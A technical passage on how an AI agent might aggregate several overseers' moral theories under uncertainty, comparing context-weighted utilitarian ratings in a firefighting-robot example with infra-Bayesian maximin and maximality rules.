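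Recent work on moral disagreement questions whether an AI should always respect unanimity. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) describes a firefighting robot that can save only one of two hospital rooms. The left room holds insulin, which is scarce because of a blockade, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. One version of utilitarianism rates saving the left room 1 and the right room 0. Another version, which relies partly on rules, rates them 4 and 3. The two versions start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, respectively.

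The robot lacks the computing power to predict consequences reliably. Szabo and Modgil therefore cut the weight of each rating that depends on such predictions to a tenth. This reduces every weight except that of the rule-based rating of the right room. They then rescale the weights for each room to add up to 1.

| | Weights for the two theories | Ratings | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 0.60 and 0.40 | 1 and 4 | 2.20 |
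| Right room | 0.13 and 0.87 | 0 and 3 | 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient even though both theories prefer the insulin. Szabo and Modgil don't consider this a defect and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They prove that it can happen under a broad class of rules if the context can change the weights freely for each option.

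An infra-Bayesian agent that uses the same weights, or range of weights, for both rooms can't reverse a unanimous preference in this way. It can still account for unreliable predictions by treating the length of the blockade as Knightian uncertainty. If the insulin could be worth nothing, the left room has a lower expectation of 0, while the right room is still worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The robot again saves the patient, but the theories no longer prefer the left room in every case. This seems a better solution because it applies the doubt to the prediction that caused it.

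### The two approaches compared

The table compares an agent that keeps every overseer's view and uses E-admissibility or maximality with an infra-Bayesian agent that uses maximin.

| | Permissive rules | Infra-Bayesian maximin | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, if facts are agreed | Respected | Respected | None |
| Weights | Optional limits on a range | Used by a mixture, ignored by a union | How designers build the set |
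| Order of pooling and updating | Makes no difference | Matters if overseers renormalise first | The update |
| Consistency over time | The planned action stays permitted, but the agent may switch | The agent keeps to its plan | The update, which needs a-measures |
| Manipulation | A lie can't remove another overseer's favourite option | One lie can change the choice | The decision rule |
| Indecision | Reported as a list of options | Resolved | The decision rule |

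The order of pooling and updating matters in the earlier example with distributions P and Q. Suppose one overseer believes P and another believes Q. If the agent takes the union of their beliefs before the evidence appears, it picks action x, as planned. If each overseer first updates alone, the infra-Bayesian update is Bayes' rule, and the value of the excluded branch is lost. The agent then takes the union of their updated beliefs and picks y. To avoid this, the overseers would have to report unnormalised a-measures and leave the renormalising to the agent.

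The veto and the forced choice come from maximin, not from infra-Bayesian sets. Maximin over the ordinary convex hull of v1 and v2 also picks B, and maximality over the infra-Bayesian union permits A, B and C. Nash bargaining, however, needs more than a credal set. In the worst case for C, the opponent's weights on the three overseers add up to about 1.31, whereas the weights in a credal set must add up to 1.

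Designers can therefore use both rules on the same set. Whenever maximality permits several options, the assistant could ask the overseers to choose, and use maximin or Nash bargaining only if they can't answer in time.
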